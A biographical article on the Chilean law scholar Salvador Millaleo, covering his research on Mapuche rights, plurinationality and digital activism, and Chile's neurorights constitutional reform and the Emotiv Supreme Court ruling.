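# Salvador Millaleo: Chilean law scholar on digital rights and neurorights

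## What training and positions has Salvador Millaleo had?

Salvador Millaleo Hernández is a Chilean lawyer with a doctorate in sociology who teaches at the Faculty of Law of the Universidad de Chile, in Santiago. He is Mapuche, the largest Indigenous people of Chile, and most of his recent research concerns the rights of Indigenous peoples. He has also written books and essays on digital activism, the use of the internet and social media to organise, protest and press political demands. Outside the university, he has worked as a legislative adviser in Congress, sat on the council of the national human rights institution and, for a few weeks in 2022, coordinated Indigenous affairs for the government.

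Digital rights are human rights as they apply online, such as privacy, free expression, data protection and access to the internet. Neurotechnology means devices and methods that record or alter brain or nervous system activity. Neurorights are proposed rights, such as a right to mental privacy, that protect the brain and mind from misuse of neurotechnology. Chile began trying them early, when its Congress added protection of brain activity to the constitution in October 2021 through Law 21.383.

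Lawyers who go on to a doctorate in sociology do not usually end up writing about technology. Millaleo's doctorate, however, was about software.

### Law in Santiago, sociology in Bielefeld

Millaleo earned his law degree at the Universidad de Chile, according to a profile by Digitally Connected, a network concerned with young people and digital media. The wiki entry *Salvador Millaleo* gives the year as 1999. He earned his doctorate in Germany at Universität Bielefeld, which lists his thesis under its Faculty of Sociology with a completion date of 9 December 2009. The thesis has a German title that translates as "The politics of free/libre open source software in Latin America: on the technopolitical regime of software in Argentina, Brazil and Chile".

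Free or open source software comes with a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and pass on the code. It became a political question in Latin America in the 2000s, when governments had to decide whether ministries and schools should keep paying for proprietary programs or move to software they could inspect and adapt themselves. Brazil's federal government was a prominent supporter of the move. The title of Millaleo's thesis places software inside a "technopolitical regime" and compares three countries, so the thesis dealt with technology as something that states and political actors shape. The title doesn't reveal what the thesis concluded, but his interest in the politics of technology goes back to at least 2009, before Chile's debate on neurorights began.

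### University posts

In 2015 Millaleo and a colleague taught the general theory of law to beginners at the Universidad de Chile, in the second part of the introduction to law, according to the colleague's curriculum vitae at the Università di Genova. The Digitally Connected profile describes Millaleo as a researcher on law and technology at the university's law faculty. The profile is undated, but it mentions his membership of a council that President Michelle Bachelet set up in December 2015, so it dates from that month or later.

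Millaleo held the post part-time for some years. The Universidad de Chile's *Claustro definitivo elecciones 2021*, the faculty's electoral roll, lists him in the Department of Legal Sciences with 12 hours and half a vote, while many colleagues have 44 hours and a full vote. Part-time appointments are common in the faculty, and they leave room for the advisory and public work that takes up much of his career. The wiki entry also lists teaching at the universities Diego Portales, Alberto Hurtado and Andrés Bello, and the direction of an Indigenous rights programme at the Chile 21 Foundation, but without dates or references. It does cite a faculty notice, published on 24 March 2025, for his promotion to associate professor in the university's "ordinary" career, the track for academics who do research as well as teach.

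Millaleo also belongs to the faculty's Human Rights Centre, founded in 2002 as the first university centre of its kind in Chile. The centre counted him among its six academics in 2023 and lists him among eight in its report on 2025 (Centro de Derechos Humanos, Universidad de Chile, 2026). Its six lines of research are democracy and the rule of law, structural discrimination, feminism, security, economic and social rights, and business. None is about technology, although the wiki entry names the internet as one of Millaleo's specialities, along with Indigenous rights and fundamental rights.

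Some of his teaching at the centre is for public officials. In 2025 he was one of four lecturers on a ten-hour course about human rights institutions for 40 employees of the national human rights institution, where he had once been a council member. He also teaches in a programme for 200 members of Chile's uniformed police, the Carabineros, who deal directly with the public in the Santiago region. That programme began in October 2024 and runs into 2026.

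### Public roles

The Digitally Connected profile lists Millaleo as a legislative adviser in the National Congress. Such advisers help members and committees analyse and draft bills. The profile does not name the legislator or the bills, so the position shows little more than that he knew the lawmaking process from the inside.

Millaleo served on the citizens' council of observers during the first of several efforts to replace Chile's constitution. The constitution in force dates from 1980, under the military dictatorship. Bachelet's government opened the effort with meetings at which citizens discussed what a new constitution should contain. The council's task was to monitor those meetings and vouch for their openness and impartiality, and it had no power to draft anything.

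In the second effort, which went much further, Chileans elected a Constitutional Convention in 2021 and gave it a year to write a complete draft. It had 155 members, with 17 seats reserved for Indigenous peoples. Voters rejected the draft in September 2022 by about 62 percent to 38. According to the wiki entry, Millaleo played a prominent role as an adviser to the Convention. Advisers had no vote, and the entry does not specify which members or committees he worked for.

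Between those two episodes he joined the council of the Instituto Nacional de Derechos Humanos (INDH), Chile's national human rights institution. According to the official gazette, the Diario Oficial (2026), the INDH's purpose under Law 20.405 is to promote and protect the human rights of everyone living in Chile, as established in the constitution, the laws, the treaties in force and the general principles of international law. The council is its highest authority. The President of the Republic appoints two councillors (who must come from different regions), the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies appoint two each, and the deans of law faculties choose one. Dividing the appointments keeps any one of these bodies from controlling an institution that has to judge the state's conduct.

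Millaleo seems not to have served the full 2019 to 2025 term listed in the wiki entry. La Tercera's Indigenous affairs page, *Asuntos indígenas*, already called him a former councillor when it reported his resignation from the government on 29 April 2022. Most likely, the appointment was due to end in 2025 and he gave up the seat by the time he entered the government or soon after.

Gabriel Boric's government took office on 11 March 2022. Millaleo became coordinator of Indigenous affairs at the Interior Ministry, under the minister, Izkia Siches. The ministry was then responsible for public order, which put his post at the centre of the conflict in the Araucanía region. Mapuche communities there claim land that the Chilean state took in the nineteenth century, and armed groups have carried out arson and shootings. Within days of taking office, Siches travelled to Temucuicui, a Mapuche community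 in the region, and encountered gunfire on the way.

Millaleo resigned about seven weeks after the government began. La Tercera reported that he had disagreed with Siches's team over how to approach the conflict, and that he and the minister had grown distant after the Temucuicui trip. Violence in the southern regions was rising at the time. The Clinic's *Salvador Millaleo, coordinador de Asuntos Indígenas del Gobierno, presentó su renuncia* also reported a series of disagreements with Siches, but worded this as unconfirmed. The wiki entry attributes the resignation only to the failed trip. La Tercera's account, which makes the trip one episode in a wider policy disagreement, fits the dates better because he resigned about six weeks after the trip.

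The wiki entry cites an interview in La Tercera, which it dates to July 2024. In the headline, Millaleo says that the government of Sebastián Piñera, Boric's conservative predecessor, had "more dialogue with the communities" than he had seen since. This was a sharp criticism of the government's dealings with Mapuche communities, coming from someone who had joined Boric's administration at its start.

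### Research on Indigenous rights

Much of Millaleo's writing on Indigenous peoples draws on the idea of plurinationality. A plurinational state recognises that several nations live within it and gives them rights as peoples, usually including some self-government, in addition to their members' rights as individual citizens. The Convention's draft declared Chile plurinational. This was a large step because Chile's constitutions had never mentioned Indigenous peoples, and hardly anyone in the country had worked out beforehand what it would mean. The parties began the process with rudimentary proposals, and specialists used the word in different senses.

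Millaleo Hernández (2022), in *Perspectivas de la Plurinacionalidad para el Proceso Constituyente en el Chile Actual*, argues that recognition is indispensable. He starts from a general premise of modern constitutionalism, that no one can be legitimately bound by a political order without having consented to it. He considers political obligation the highest kind of obligation because it concerns what people owe to their own community, and he concludes that a democratic community is legitimate only if it stands in the right relation to those it binds. The consent premise bears on the Mapuche, whose territory Chile took by military occupation. If consent makes a constitution binding, then a people that had no part in founding the state has a claim to take part in founding it anew.

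Consent may be too broad a basis for this argument. For the premise, Millaleo cites the philosopher A. John Simmons, who is best known for arguing that hardly any citizen of any state has actually consented to it, so most people have no general duty to obey the law as such. On that view, the Chilean majority is no more bound than the Mapuche, and the argument gives no special reason to recognise Indigenous nations. A defender of plurinationality can answer that the consent at issue is collective. Chileans as a people have at least had constituent assemblies, plebiscites and representatives who acted in their name, while the Mapuche as a people came under the state by force. This is a fair answer, but it assumes that peoples as well as individuals can give or withhold consent, which is close to what opponents of plurinationality deny.

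Millaleo kept writing about plurinationality through its political defeat. Debates Indígenas, a magazine on Indigenous affairs, published his essays "Opening a path to plurinationality", on the Convention and native peoples, and "Like sorcerer's apprentices", on the rejection of plurinationality. Cairn.info's *Salvador Millaleo* lists a 2023 article on the Mapuche, subtitled "Beyond invisibility", in the French journal *Multitudes*. In 2025 he published a 208-page book with Francisco Soto, Claudio Fuentes and Sofía Brito on citizen participation in Chile's constitution-making from 2015 to 2023. That period included the citizens' meetings, the Convention and a further draft that voters also rejected, in December 2023. Millaleo had been first an observer of the process and then an adviser.

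His other recent work takes up narrower legal questions. A 2025 chapter covers the struggle to make Mapudungun, the Mapuche language, official and the recognition of Indigenous languages in Chile. Another chapter, in a Human Rights Centre volume on discrimination, weighs the benefits and difficulties of applying the concept of vulnerability to Indigenous peoples. The concept matters in human rights law because courts expect states to do more for groups that they class as vulnerable. But it fits Indigenous peoples awkwardly because it groups them with children, older people and migrants as people in need of protection, while many of their claims are about governing themselves. Universidad Alberto Hurtado (2026) lists another 2025 publication on Indigenous peoples, which Millaleo wrote with Hugo Rojas and Miriam Shaftoe.

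Millaleo's largest current project studies how Indigenous views of nature, law and society could enter the idea of a "just transition", which normally means a shift away from fossil fuels that does not leave workers or poor regions to bear the burden. It is funded by a grant Millaleo won in 2024 from Fondecyt, the Chilean state's main fund for individual research projects. According to the Centro de Derechos Humanos, the project works with the Lican Antay, Colla, Mapuche and Yagán peoples and covers the national lithium strategy, the expansion of protected natural areas, and renewable energy. These policies all have an environmental justification, but they can take land or water that Indigenous communities regard as theirs. Lithium, for example, is needed for electric car batteries, and Chile pumps it as brine from beneath salt flats in the northern desert, where the Lican Antay live and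 water is scarce.

Millaleo also directs a network of researchers on Indigenous peoples across the Universidad de Chile. The network won university funding in 2024 and held a two-day seminar in October 2025. Part of its purpose is to help carry out the university's policy of bringing Indigenous peoples, cultures and languages into its work. In a separate project at the Human Rights Centre, he and three colleagues are studying "structural" judgments, in which a court orders the state to correct a general failing instead of compensating a single claimant. They are asking whether critics are right to call such judgments judicial activism when the court faces discrimination built into institutions.

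## What has Millaleo written about the internet, activism and rights?

Millaleo's writing on the internet is mostly about protest. Between 2011 and 2013 he published an essay and two co-written books on how Chilean movements used websites and social networks, and he later wrote a chapter on Mapuche online media. These works discuss rights mainly as protesters' demands. His 2015 article on online platforms comes closer to discussing the legal rules that govern internet users.

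### Two protests that broke through

In *La ciberpolítica de los movimientos sociales en Chile*, Millaleo Hernández (2011) uses "cyberpolitics" to mean politics conducted through information technology. He calls the essay exploratory and asks how far online opinion and debate were changing Chile's public sphere. He borrows the philosopher Nancy Fraser's definition of a public sphere as a forum where citizens take part in politics by discussing common problems. Millaleo thought Chile's was in poor shape because the elected governments that followed the dictatorship had removed many, but not all, legal limits on expression, and a handful of owners controlled most of television, radio and the press. Perhaps groups that these media ignored could build a public of their own online.

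He looked for an answer in two protests, using press reports and earlier research. The first was the "Penguin Revolution" of 2006, named after the uniforms of the secondary-school students who led it. They began in late April by asking for a free transport pass and a free university entrance exam, then demanded the repeal of an education law inherited from the dictatorship. Each school ran its own assembly and could dismiss its spokespeople at any time. The students coordinated mainly by mobile phone, sent messages to whole classes over MSN Messenger, emailed documents between regions and published their own news on Fotolog, a photo-blogging site. President Bachelet eventually endorsed their demands on national radio and television.

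Millaleo found no strategy behind this use of technology. Teenagers used the tools they already used every day, and being online changed little in what they said. He judged that the alternative public they had created was fragmentary and short-lived, without lasting places for debate.

His second case moved much faster. On 24 August 2010 a regional environmental commission voted 15 to 4 to approve Barrancones, a coal-fired power station near the Punta de Choros marine reserves. President Piñera had promised as a candidate to oppose such plants. The commission voted at eleven in the morning, and by seven that evening more than 3,000 people had gathered in central Santiago, while others marched on Congress in Valparaíso. Two days later the government announced that the plant would go somewhere else.

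The reaction was less spontaneous than it looked. Local officials and fishing unions had campaigned against power stations in the area since 2007, and eight days before the vote they had sent the president a letter with 27,000 signatures. A publicity campaign, Chao Pescao, had also made a documentary and a video with well-known actors and musicians, and had briefed opinion leaders. One of its organisers estimated that some 10,000 people were waiting for the signal.

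Millaleo concludes that technology alone did not create a mass movement in either case. Both protests needed offline organisation, and both used the internet to bring people onto the streets. This is his most durable claim on the subject, and his later cases mostly support it. The essay is weaker on why some campaigns succeed. Millaleo defines success as visibility in the mainstream media, whatever the concrete results, and he examines only successes, although he notes that failed campaigns outnumber effective ones. Barrancones also gives little support to the hope of better public debate, since he concedes that the protest's speed and advertising design spread shared emotion more than deliberation.

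### The repertoire of contention and twenty websites

Two years later, Millaleo and the sociologist Patricio Velasco (2013) studied a larger sample in *Activismo digital en Chile*, examining 20 initiatives to see what forms of protest Chileans had developed online. They started from a survey of online activism in early 2012, chose cases with some national relevance, and analysed the content of the websites and their social media accounts. The book was part of a project of the Fundación Democracia y Desarrollo, with Canadian funding and the collaboration of Derechos Digitales, a Chilean digital rights organisation.

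They organise the material around the repertoire of contention, the set of protest methods that a movement knows and uses. The sociologist Charles Tilly developed the idea to explain why protesters keep using a few familiar methods when they could in principle do almost anything. People learn methods from their own conflicts and from watching other people's, and governments allow some methods and forbid others. Tilly described an older repertoire, in which people acted locally and directly against a particular abuse, and a modern one, from the mid-nineteenth century on, in which they target the national state with methods any movement can borrow.

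Both repertoires required people to be in the same place. The sociologists Jennifer Earl and Katrina Kimport argued that the internet had produced a third, because online protest needs neither physical presence nor a lasting movement. Millaleo and Velasco divide this digital repertoire into three types, from least to most online. "E-mobilisation" uses the internet to organise a street protest. "E-tactics", such as online petitions and email campaigns, bring familiar methods online. An "e-movement" exists only online.

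The authors then add their own classification, which they call provisional. It is based on whether an initiative appeals to a particular identity or to the public at large, and on how much its users can do. The numbers below are totals of their case-by-case verdicts.

| Type | Appeal | Interactivity | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Particular identity | Low | Greenpeace Chile | 13 |
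| Guerrilla | Particular identity | High | Cineducación, a site for sharing and editing student protest videos | 1 |
| Empowerment | General public | High | Plebiscito Ciudadano | 4 |
| Meta-activism | General public | Low | Movilízate Chile, a news channel on the student movement | 1 |
| Between empowerment and meta-activism | General public | Mixed | Sentidos Comunes, a youth media platform | 1 |

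One example Millaleo and Velasco describe is Plebiscito Ciudadano ("citizens' plebiscite"), a site that held a public vote on a rare diseases bill the health minister had promised. Visitors first watched a short video and read a text discussing the bill. To vote, they logged in with a Twitter or Facebook account, confirmed they were over 14, and entered their full name and RUT, the Chilean national identity number. They voted for or against the bill and could argue about it on Facebook. The organisers also opened physical polling tables and published a map of them. Almost 210,000 people had voted by the time Millaleo and Velasco described the site. Voting closed on 11 September, and participants could then choose the next subject.

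A plebiscite is an old method, but this one targeted the national legislature, as in Tilly's modern repertoire. The site counts as an e-tactic because the internet removed the need to gather and made it easy to involve a great many people. The authors rate its interactivity as high because users could vote, discuss and set the agenda. They class it as empowerment because they found no political line and no appeal to a particular group. It remained unclear whether the votes would sway any legislator, and this can't be determined from the turnout.

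Most of the other initiatives involved their visitors far less. Millaleo and Velasco found that Chilean activists generally used the internet as an extra outlet for messages composed elsewhere. Their sites relied on text and sought supporters, but seldom invited anyone to help shape the cause. Only a few led to marches or other gatherings. Millaleo and Velasco also found no political software, no campaigns designed for mobile phones and no hacktivism (protest by hacking).

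The last of these findings is hard to reconcile with Millaleo's earlier essay. He reported there that a hacker group replaced the front page of the national environmental commission's website with the Chao Pescao video in August 2010, and that the students' movement briefly interfered with a government testing site in 2006. Chao Pescao is also one of the book's 20 cases. The discrepancy probably comes from the book's method, which was to study the public websites of organised campaigns. Hackers have good reason not to run such sites, so this method would miss them.

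The classification is also open to question. Vota Inteligente, a site that helps citizens in general to follow Congress, offers little interaction and so fits the definition of meta-activism, yet the authors call it a window. The sample also includes the project's partners. Derechos Digitales had led one of the campaigns, and the foundation distributed the book through another of the sites, El Quinto Poder. Window activism leads by such a wide margin that the broad finding still holds, but the exact count depends on some debatable decisions.

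The sociologist Stéphanie Alenda raised a deeper objection in a commentary in the same volume. Scholars of contention usually study strikes, riots and revolutions, and she asks whether these sites count as contention if most of them only publicise a cause and collect supporters. Her doubt is reasonable for a site like Vota Inteligente, which mainly gives out information. It is less persuasive for the campaign against dams in Patagonia, whose organisers used their site and social media accounts to call people to demonstrations. More than 30,000 people joined protests in several cities on 9 May 2011.

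### Why activists kept to simple tools

Alenda suggested another theory, by the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot, about how people justify what they do. Millaleo and Cárcamo (2013) use it in *Medios sociales y acción colectiva en Chile* to ask how online activism turns into collective action. Pablo Cárcamo, also a sociologist, was a researcher at Derechos Digitales. For this second book, published eight months after the first, they analysed 15 interviews from May and June 2013 with people in 11 organisations, whose causes ranged from education and the environment to cycling.

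Funding made a large difference to how the organisations campaigned. The four well-funded ones worked with advertising professionals and treated social networks as one part of a campaign that also included the press, Congress and work in the streets. The other seven relied on volunteers and learned by trial and error. Both groups found online attention unpredictable, because an unrelated news story could draw attention away from a carefully planned message.

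Interviewees described Twitter as a place for the elite and Facebook as a place for everyone else. Seven of the 11 organisations had more followers on Twitter than likes on Facebook, although Chile had 9.8 million Facebook accounts and only about 2 million active Twitter users. Millaleo and Cárcamo take this as evidence that the organisations preferred Twitter for its influential users. But follower numbers also depend on the audience, and people interested in politics may have been more inclined to follow an organisation on Twitter.

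Millaleo and Cárcamo's main argument in the book is that two beliefs together led activists to restrain themselves online. Activists thought social networks were democratising, because neglected groups could reach the public without going through an editor. They also thought the digital divide, the unequal access to the internet and skill in using it, limited what online campaigns could achieve. In Boltanski and Thévenot's terms, the first belief rests on a civic standard (whether an action serves the common interest) and the second on an industrial one (whether it works). Activists therefore went online because it seemed right, but put little into demanding tools because they expected little from them. That would help explain why window activism was so common.

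Several interviewees gave a simpler explanation, lack of money. But rich and poor organisations alike held both beliefs, and even the rich ones made little use of advanced tools for measuring their impact. This supports the argument, though a sample of 11 organisations is too small to support it strongly. The interviewees' concern about the digital divide also had little practical effect. Four organisations trained their own members to use social networks, and only one of those also trained outsiders.

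In a commentary on the book, the communication scholar Sebastián Valenzuela observed that many of the world's protest movements of 2011 had already faded or entered formal politics, with leaders of Chile's student movement running for office. He thought it too early to say whether movements organised online were less durable than others. Gabriel Boric, a former student leader, won a seat in Congress that same month and the presidency eight years later, so the movement had lasting political consequences. Those consequences came through parties and elections, which fits Millaleo and Velasco's observation that online initiatives rarely sustained a long political project on their own platforms.

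### Mapuche media and a hostile press

One of the 20 initiatives in the first book was ÑukeMapu, a Mapuche documentation site that began as a project at Uppsala University in Sweden and went online in 1997. The book classed it as a "window" because readers could download studies but not respond. Millaleo later came to value such sites more highly. In *Activismo digital y la nación mapuche en Chile*, a chapter that cites sources up to 2020, he credits them with giving Mapuche intellectuals room for sustained argument while the web was still uncrowded. He considers more recent Mapuche activity on social networks less influential than those early sites.

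The chapter examines what digital media can do for a people whom the national press ignores or portrays as violent. Millaleo uses the political scientist Andrew Chadwick's idea of a hybrid media system, in which old and new media constantly affect each other. On this view, an independent website isn't enough, because television and newspapers can still determine how most of the country understands a conflict.

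Mapuche journalists responded by building news organisations. Mapuexpress, online since 1999, publishes statements from communities with little editing and reports on disputes over land, water and energy projects. Its staff compare their work to the *werken*'s, the traditional messenger who carried news between communities. Azkintuwe published 44 editions between 2003 and 2013, in print and online, and covered Mapuche life in both Chile and Argentina. Werken, named after the same messenger, began in 2012 and focuses on recent territorial conflicts with companies and the state.

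Millaleo then follows four campaigns. In one, residents of the coastal town of Mehuín and nearby Mapuche-Lafkenche communities opposed a pipeline that would have carried pulp mill waste to the sea. They started a blog in 2008, and supporters added videos and hashtags. The online campaign never attracted a large following, but the company could not build the pipeline because residents physically prevented the technical studies it needed for a permit. Millaleo thinks the online campaign helped to hold the communities together, which is plausible, but the opposition had organised in 1996, twelve years before the blog.

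The next two campaigns arose from the same crime. In January 2013 an elderly landowning couple, Werner Luchsinger and Vivian Mackay, died in an arson attack on their home, and much of the press linked the deaths to the Mapuche movement as a whole. CLACPI, an Indigenous film organisation, responded with Sumando Voces ("adding voices"), a series of short videos that called for peace and an informed discussion of Indigenous demands. The campaign was carefully planned and included the writer Eduardo Galeano and the former judge Baltasar Garzón, but hardly anyone noticed it and the press coverage did not change.

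The campaign for Francisca Linconao was less planned but had more effect. Linconao is a *machi*, a Mapuche healer and spiritual authority, who in 2009 won the first Chilean judgment to uphold rights under the International Labour Organization's convention on Indigenous peoples. Prosecutors later accused her of taking part in the Luchsinger-Mackay killings, and she spent more than nine months in pre-trial detention. Supporters circulated her picture, interviews and reports on her failing health, and feminist and international groups joined them. The courts moved her to house arrest and later acquitted her. A higher court annulled that verdict, but she was acquitted again at another trial in 2018. Millaleo shows that the campaign made her widely known and gave the public a different picture of her, but not that it influenced the judges, who acquitted her for lack of evidence.

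In Monedas de Libertad ("coins of freedom"), one of the four campaigns, the Mapuche outlet Aukin asked people in October 2018 to draw three black bars across the Mapuche woman on the 100-peso coin, as if she were in a cell, and to post a photograph of it. Musicians and actors took part, but the campaign did not spread far or lead to wider protest.

Millaleo concludes that the press could shut out Mapuche campaigns fairly easily unless people were also protesting in the streets. His cases support this, especially Linconao's. He also says that successful campaigns in Chile need coordinated planning and professional resources, but his evidence suggests otherwise. Sumando Voces failed despite its planning and celebrity involvement, while Linconao's supporters improvised. A movement already active offline seems to matter more than a good communications plan, much as it did in 2006.

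### Rights, privacy and the power of platforms

The Mapuche chapter also contains the most explicit language about rights in these four works, although much of it comes from the people Millaleo describes. The Mapuexpress team claims a right to communication, information and free expression, and holds that the state owes reparations to Indigenous peoples who still face censorship and racism. Azkintuwe also promoted the right to communication. For a people with little access to national media, such a right could require more than freedom from censorship, such as public support for their own outlets. Millaleo sympathizes with the claim but doesn't work out what the law should provide.

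Millaleo Hernández gives surveillance less space than its seriousness would suggest. In a footnote, he reports that police intelligence officers illegally monitored Richard Curinao, one of Werken's founders, in 2017, during an operation in which officers fabricated evidence to accuse Mapuche leaders of terrorism. A year earlier, detectives had pressed Curinao to reveal his sources. These were direct attacks on privacy and press freedom, and they could frighten off the people a community news site depends on. Yet the chapter's conclusions are about media strategy. The book with Cárcamo mentions surveillance only when it summarizes the writer Evgeny Morozov's warning that governments use social networks to censor, watch people and spread propaganda.

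The first book similarly passes over privacy. Millaleo and Velasco remark that the Plebiscito Ciudadano site did not disclose who had started it, but they never connect this to its collection of names, identity numbers and political opinions from a great many people. They also quote, without comment, a notice on the consumer complaints site Reclamos that it would publish each complainant's IP number, which can help to identify an internet connection.

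Internet access receives more attention, but Millaleo and Cárcamo treat the digital divide as a practical limit on what campaigns can achieve. They don't ask whether people are entitled to a connection or who should pay for it. Millaleo and Velasco discuss copyright through Trato Justo para Todos ("a fair deal for all"), a 2010 campaign by Derechos Digitales for exceptions that would let teachers, students, journalists and others use protected works. They describe the lobbying and assess the website but don't address the legal merits.

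Millaleo Hernández (2015) turns from activists to the companies whose services they use. In the law journal article *Los intermediarios de Internet como agentes normativos*, he argues that internet intermediaries, such as internet providers, search engines and social networks, have outgrown their classic role as neutral carriers of other people's content. They can regulate by code, meaning that a service's design determines what its users can do. A filter that blocks an upload, for example, works like a legal prohibition, except that it takes effect at once and without a judge.

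According to Millaleo Hernández, governments had struggled to control the internet directly, and this power let them do so through the companies. Criminal liability expanded as a result. *Los intermediarios de Internet como agentes normativos* describes how the policies strengthened public control over users in areas that the authorities regarded as dangerous to society, including child pornography, offences against honour and violations of privacy. Privacy here is one of the grounds for controlling users, rather than a user's protection against the state or the platform.

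The article also complicates the earlier work on protest. The 2011 essay lists independence from the state and from economic power among the conditions for a genuine online public sphere. The students of 2006 and the opponents of Barrancones depended on commercial services. A campaign on such services may bypass newspaper editors but still be subject to a platform's rules, and its independence is fragile if governments can act through the platform.

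Platform law in Chile now covers much more than criminal liability. Derechos Digitales' *Regulacion de plataformas en Chile* (2026) lists existing rules on consumer protection, competition, personal data, cybersecurity and other subjects that apply to platforms of any size or business model. Millaleo was a researcher at the Universidad de Chile's centre for computer law, the Centro de Estudios en Derecho Informático, when his 2011 essay appeared. He was not on the full list of researchers the centre gave when it later commented on a bill to regulate platforms.

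## What part has Millaleo had in Chile's debates on neurorights and AI regulation?

Millaleo has no known part in either debate. Searches for his name turn up nothing by him on neurorights, neurotechnology or AI regulation. He may have addressed these subjects somewhere less visible, such as a seminar, an opinion of the INDH council or a paper for the Constitutional Convention. The posts on ChatGPT and AI ethics beside his profile on the Digitally Connected page *Salvador Millaleo* come from the site's social media feeds and were not written by him.

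The best evidence concerns the constitutional reform on brain activity. The Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), the congressional library's record of how the reform became law, includes two long guest lists from the Senate committee that handled it, dated December 2020 and April 2021. Neither names Millaleo, who had worked as a legislative adviser, though they include advisers from the offices of three senators. They also include university rectors, neuroscientists and the film director Werner Herzog. The Universidad de Chile's guests included its rector, Ennio Vivaldi, and Lorena Donoso, a professor of law and technology.

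These lists cover only the Senate's work on the reform. The Chamber of Deputies considered it afterwards, and Congress also took up the neuroprotection bill (Boletín 13.828-19), a separate proposal to regulate neurotechnology by ordinary law. Millaleo could have spoken in either of those proceedings.

Neurorights were a topic at Millaleo's faculty. The yearbook of its Human Rights Centre published *Rafael Yuste, neurobiólogo profesor en la Universidad de Columbia, sobre neuroderechos* (Iriarte Rivas and Olivares Muñoz, 2021), an interview with Yuste, the Columbia University neurobiologist behind the idea. Millaleo had no visible role in the interview, so it isn't evidence of his own views on neurorights.

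### Five proposed rights

On 7 October 2020 five senators from both government and opposition parties proposed the reform: Guido Girardi, Carolina Goic, Francisco Chahuán, Juan Antonio Coloma and Alfonso De Urresti. They had come across Yuste's ideas at the Congreso del Futuro, a science event in Chile, and took their list of rights from his Morningside Group, experts who met at Columbia in 2017. The senators also pointed to a demonstration two months earlier by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which had recorded a pig's brain activity through a wireless implant.

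The group proposed five rights:

- mental privacy, which covers the data that devices draw from the brain
- personal identity
- free will
- fair access to technology that enhances mental abilities
- protection from biased algorithms

Yuste explained the reasons for them in the yearbook interview. He said that deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes, was already changing some patients' sense of who they were. Researchers could also make mice choose one thing over another by altering their brain activity, and he expected the same to become possible in people. He feared that if only some people had access to enhancement, they would advance faster than everyone else.

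AI entered the debate through the fifth right. According to the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, the senators observed that algorithms already helped select job applicants, match couples, run search engines and transfer money. Some discriminated against minorities because they amplified patterns in the data. Neurotechnology relies on algorithms too, and the senators feared a device could introduce such a bias directly into the brain. Yuste worried more specifically that a person with an implant might experience the bias as their own thought and so have no reason to question it.

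This concern never became part of the constitution. The article that the senators drafted didn't mention algorithms, although their explanatory text treated control of bias as part of the new right's essential content. They also cited a personal data bill, then in Congress, that would let people object to automated assessments of themselves. That bill became Law 21.719 in December 2024, so Chile's legal protection against automated decisions came through data protection law rather than neurorights.

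### What Congress adopted

The senators' draft would have prohibited any authority or individual from using technology to increase, diminish or disturb a person's physical or psychological integrity without consent. In January 2021 President Piñera's government proposed a much more general text that did not mention the brain. Under it, scientific and technological progress would serve people and respect their lives and integrity. Girardi proposed a more specific amendment, which declared the brain inviolable and allowed access to neural activity only with consent and in cases set by law. The science ministry and the senators' advisers then worked out a compromise.

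The final wording, published in the Diario Oficial as *Ley núm. 21.383* (2021), keeps the government's general principle. It also requires Congress to regulate the use of science and technology on people and, in particular, to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. It names none of the five rights and drops the direct prohibition, and much of the protection now depends on Congress passing ordinary laws.

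The votes were nearly unanimous. The Senate approved the idea by 37 votes to 0 and later the detailed text by 39 to 0. In the Chamber's general vote, 143 deputies supported the reform and one abstained. In *Neuroderechos en Chile*, Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026) warn that this agreement may have hidden a lack of serious debate.

The Senate's record gives them some support. During the first vote, Senator Francisco Huenchumilla pointed out that the constitution already protected psychological integrity, and asked the committee to consult professors of constitutional law. He said the lawyer it had heard specialised in litigation. Senator José Miguel Insulza shared his doubts but changed his abstention to a vote in favour. The committee then heard a constitutional law professor, Eduardo Aldunate, and the reform lost no votes over these doubts.

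### A headset reaches the Supreme Court

The first major test came from Girardi, who had left the Senate by then. He had bought the American company Emotiv's Insight headset, which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. He complained that the company kept his brain data in its cloud and that he couldn't export it without a paid licence. Emotiv also used customers' data for research after removing their names.

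On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court overturned a lower court's decision and ruled for Girardi. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The judges held that Emotiv needed specific consent to use the data for research, even if the data were anonymous. They found violations of both psychological integrity, the part of the constitution that the reform had amended, and the older right to privacy.

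Supporters of neurorights can fairly call this ruling a success, since a consumer obtained a remedy against a foreign technology company less than two years after the reform. But it is weaker evidence that Chile needed the reform, because privacy and the existing rules on research consent could probably have justified deletion without it. The court relied on old and new protections together, so the ruling doesn't show how much the reform added.

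### Does the brain need new rights?

Yuste mainly argues that existing human rights are too vague. He told Iriarte Rivas and Olivares Muñoz that ten people asked what personal dignity means would give ten answers. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 could not have imagined a machine that alters someone's identity or choices. He also considers brain data different in kind from other personal data. A phone can reveal where its owner goes and what they write, but brain data could reveal their thoughts, which are more private than anything else.

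Belisario and colleagues answer that a new threat to a right does not create a new right. They argue that inventing a weapon doesn't change the content of the right to life, and that reading thoughts would violate the privacy the constitution already protects. They add that Chile had laws on biomedical research, informed consent in health care and sensitive personal data before the reform. In their view, the new paragraph is redundant and could confuse judges, who now have two provisions that largely overlap. They would rather have courts interpret existing rights in light of new technology.

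The vagueness argument also applies to Yuste's own proposals. Identity and free will are at least as hard to define as dignity, and Belisario and colleagues attribute the reform's modest final wording partly to legislators' difficulty defining terms such as "mind" and "thought". Yuste's case is stronger for mental privacy, where a law can specify which data it covers and what a company must do before collecting them. But ordinary legislation can do that without a new human right.

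Yuste could reply that laws on patients and research were not written for headsets sold to the general public, like the one in the Emotiv case. But the general data protection law also applied to companies outside medicine, so the gap was narrower than his argument suggests. One advantage of a constitutional rule is that a later Congress can't repeal it as easily as an ordinary law.

Yuste also hoped that neurorights would lead the way for all digital rights. He reasoned that neurotechnology affects the mind so directly that lawmakers would have to treat it as a human rights matter, and that they could then extend the same approach to AI and social networks. He saw Chile's constitutional process as a rare chance to do this from the start, while other countries were amending old laws after the harm was done. That chance passed when voters rejected the Convention's draft in 2022.

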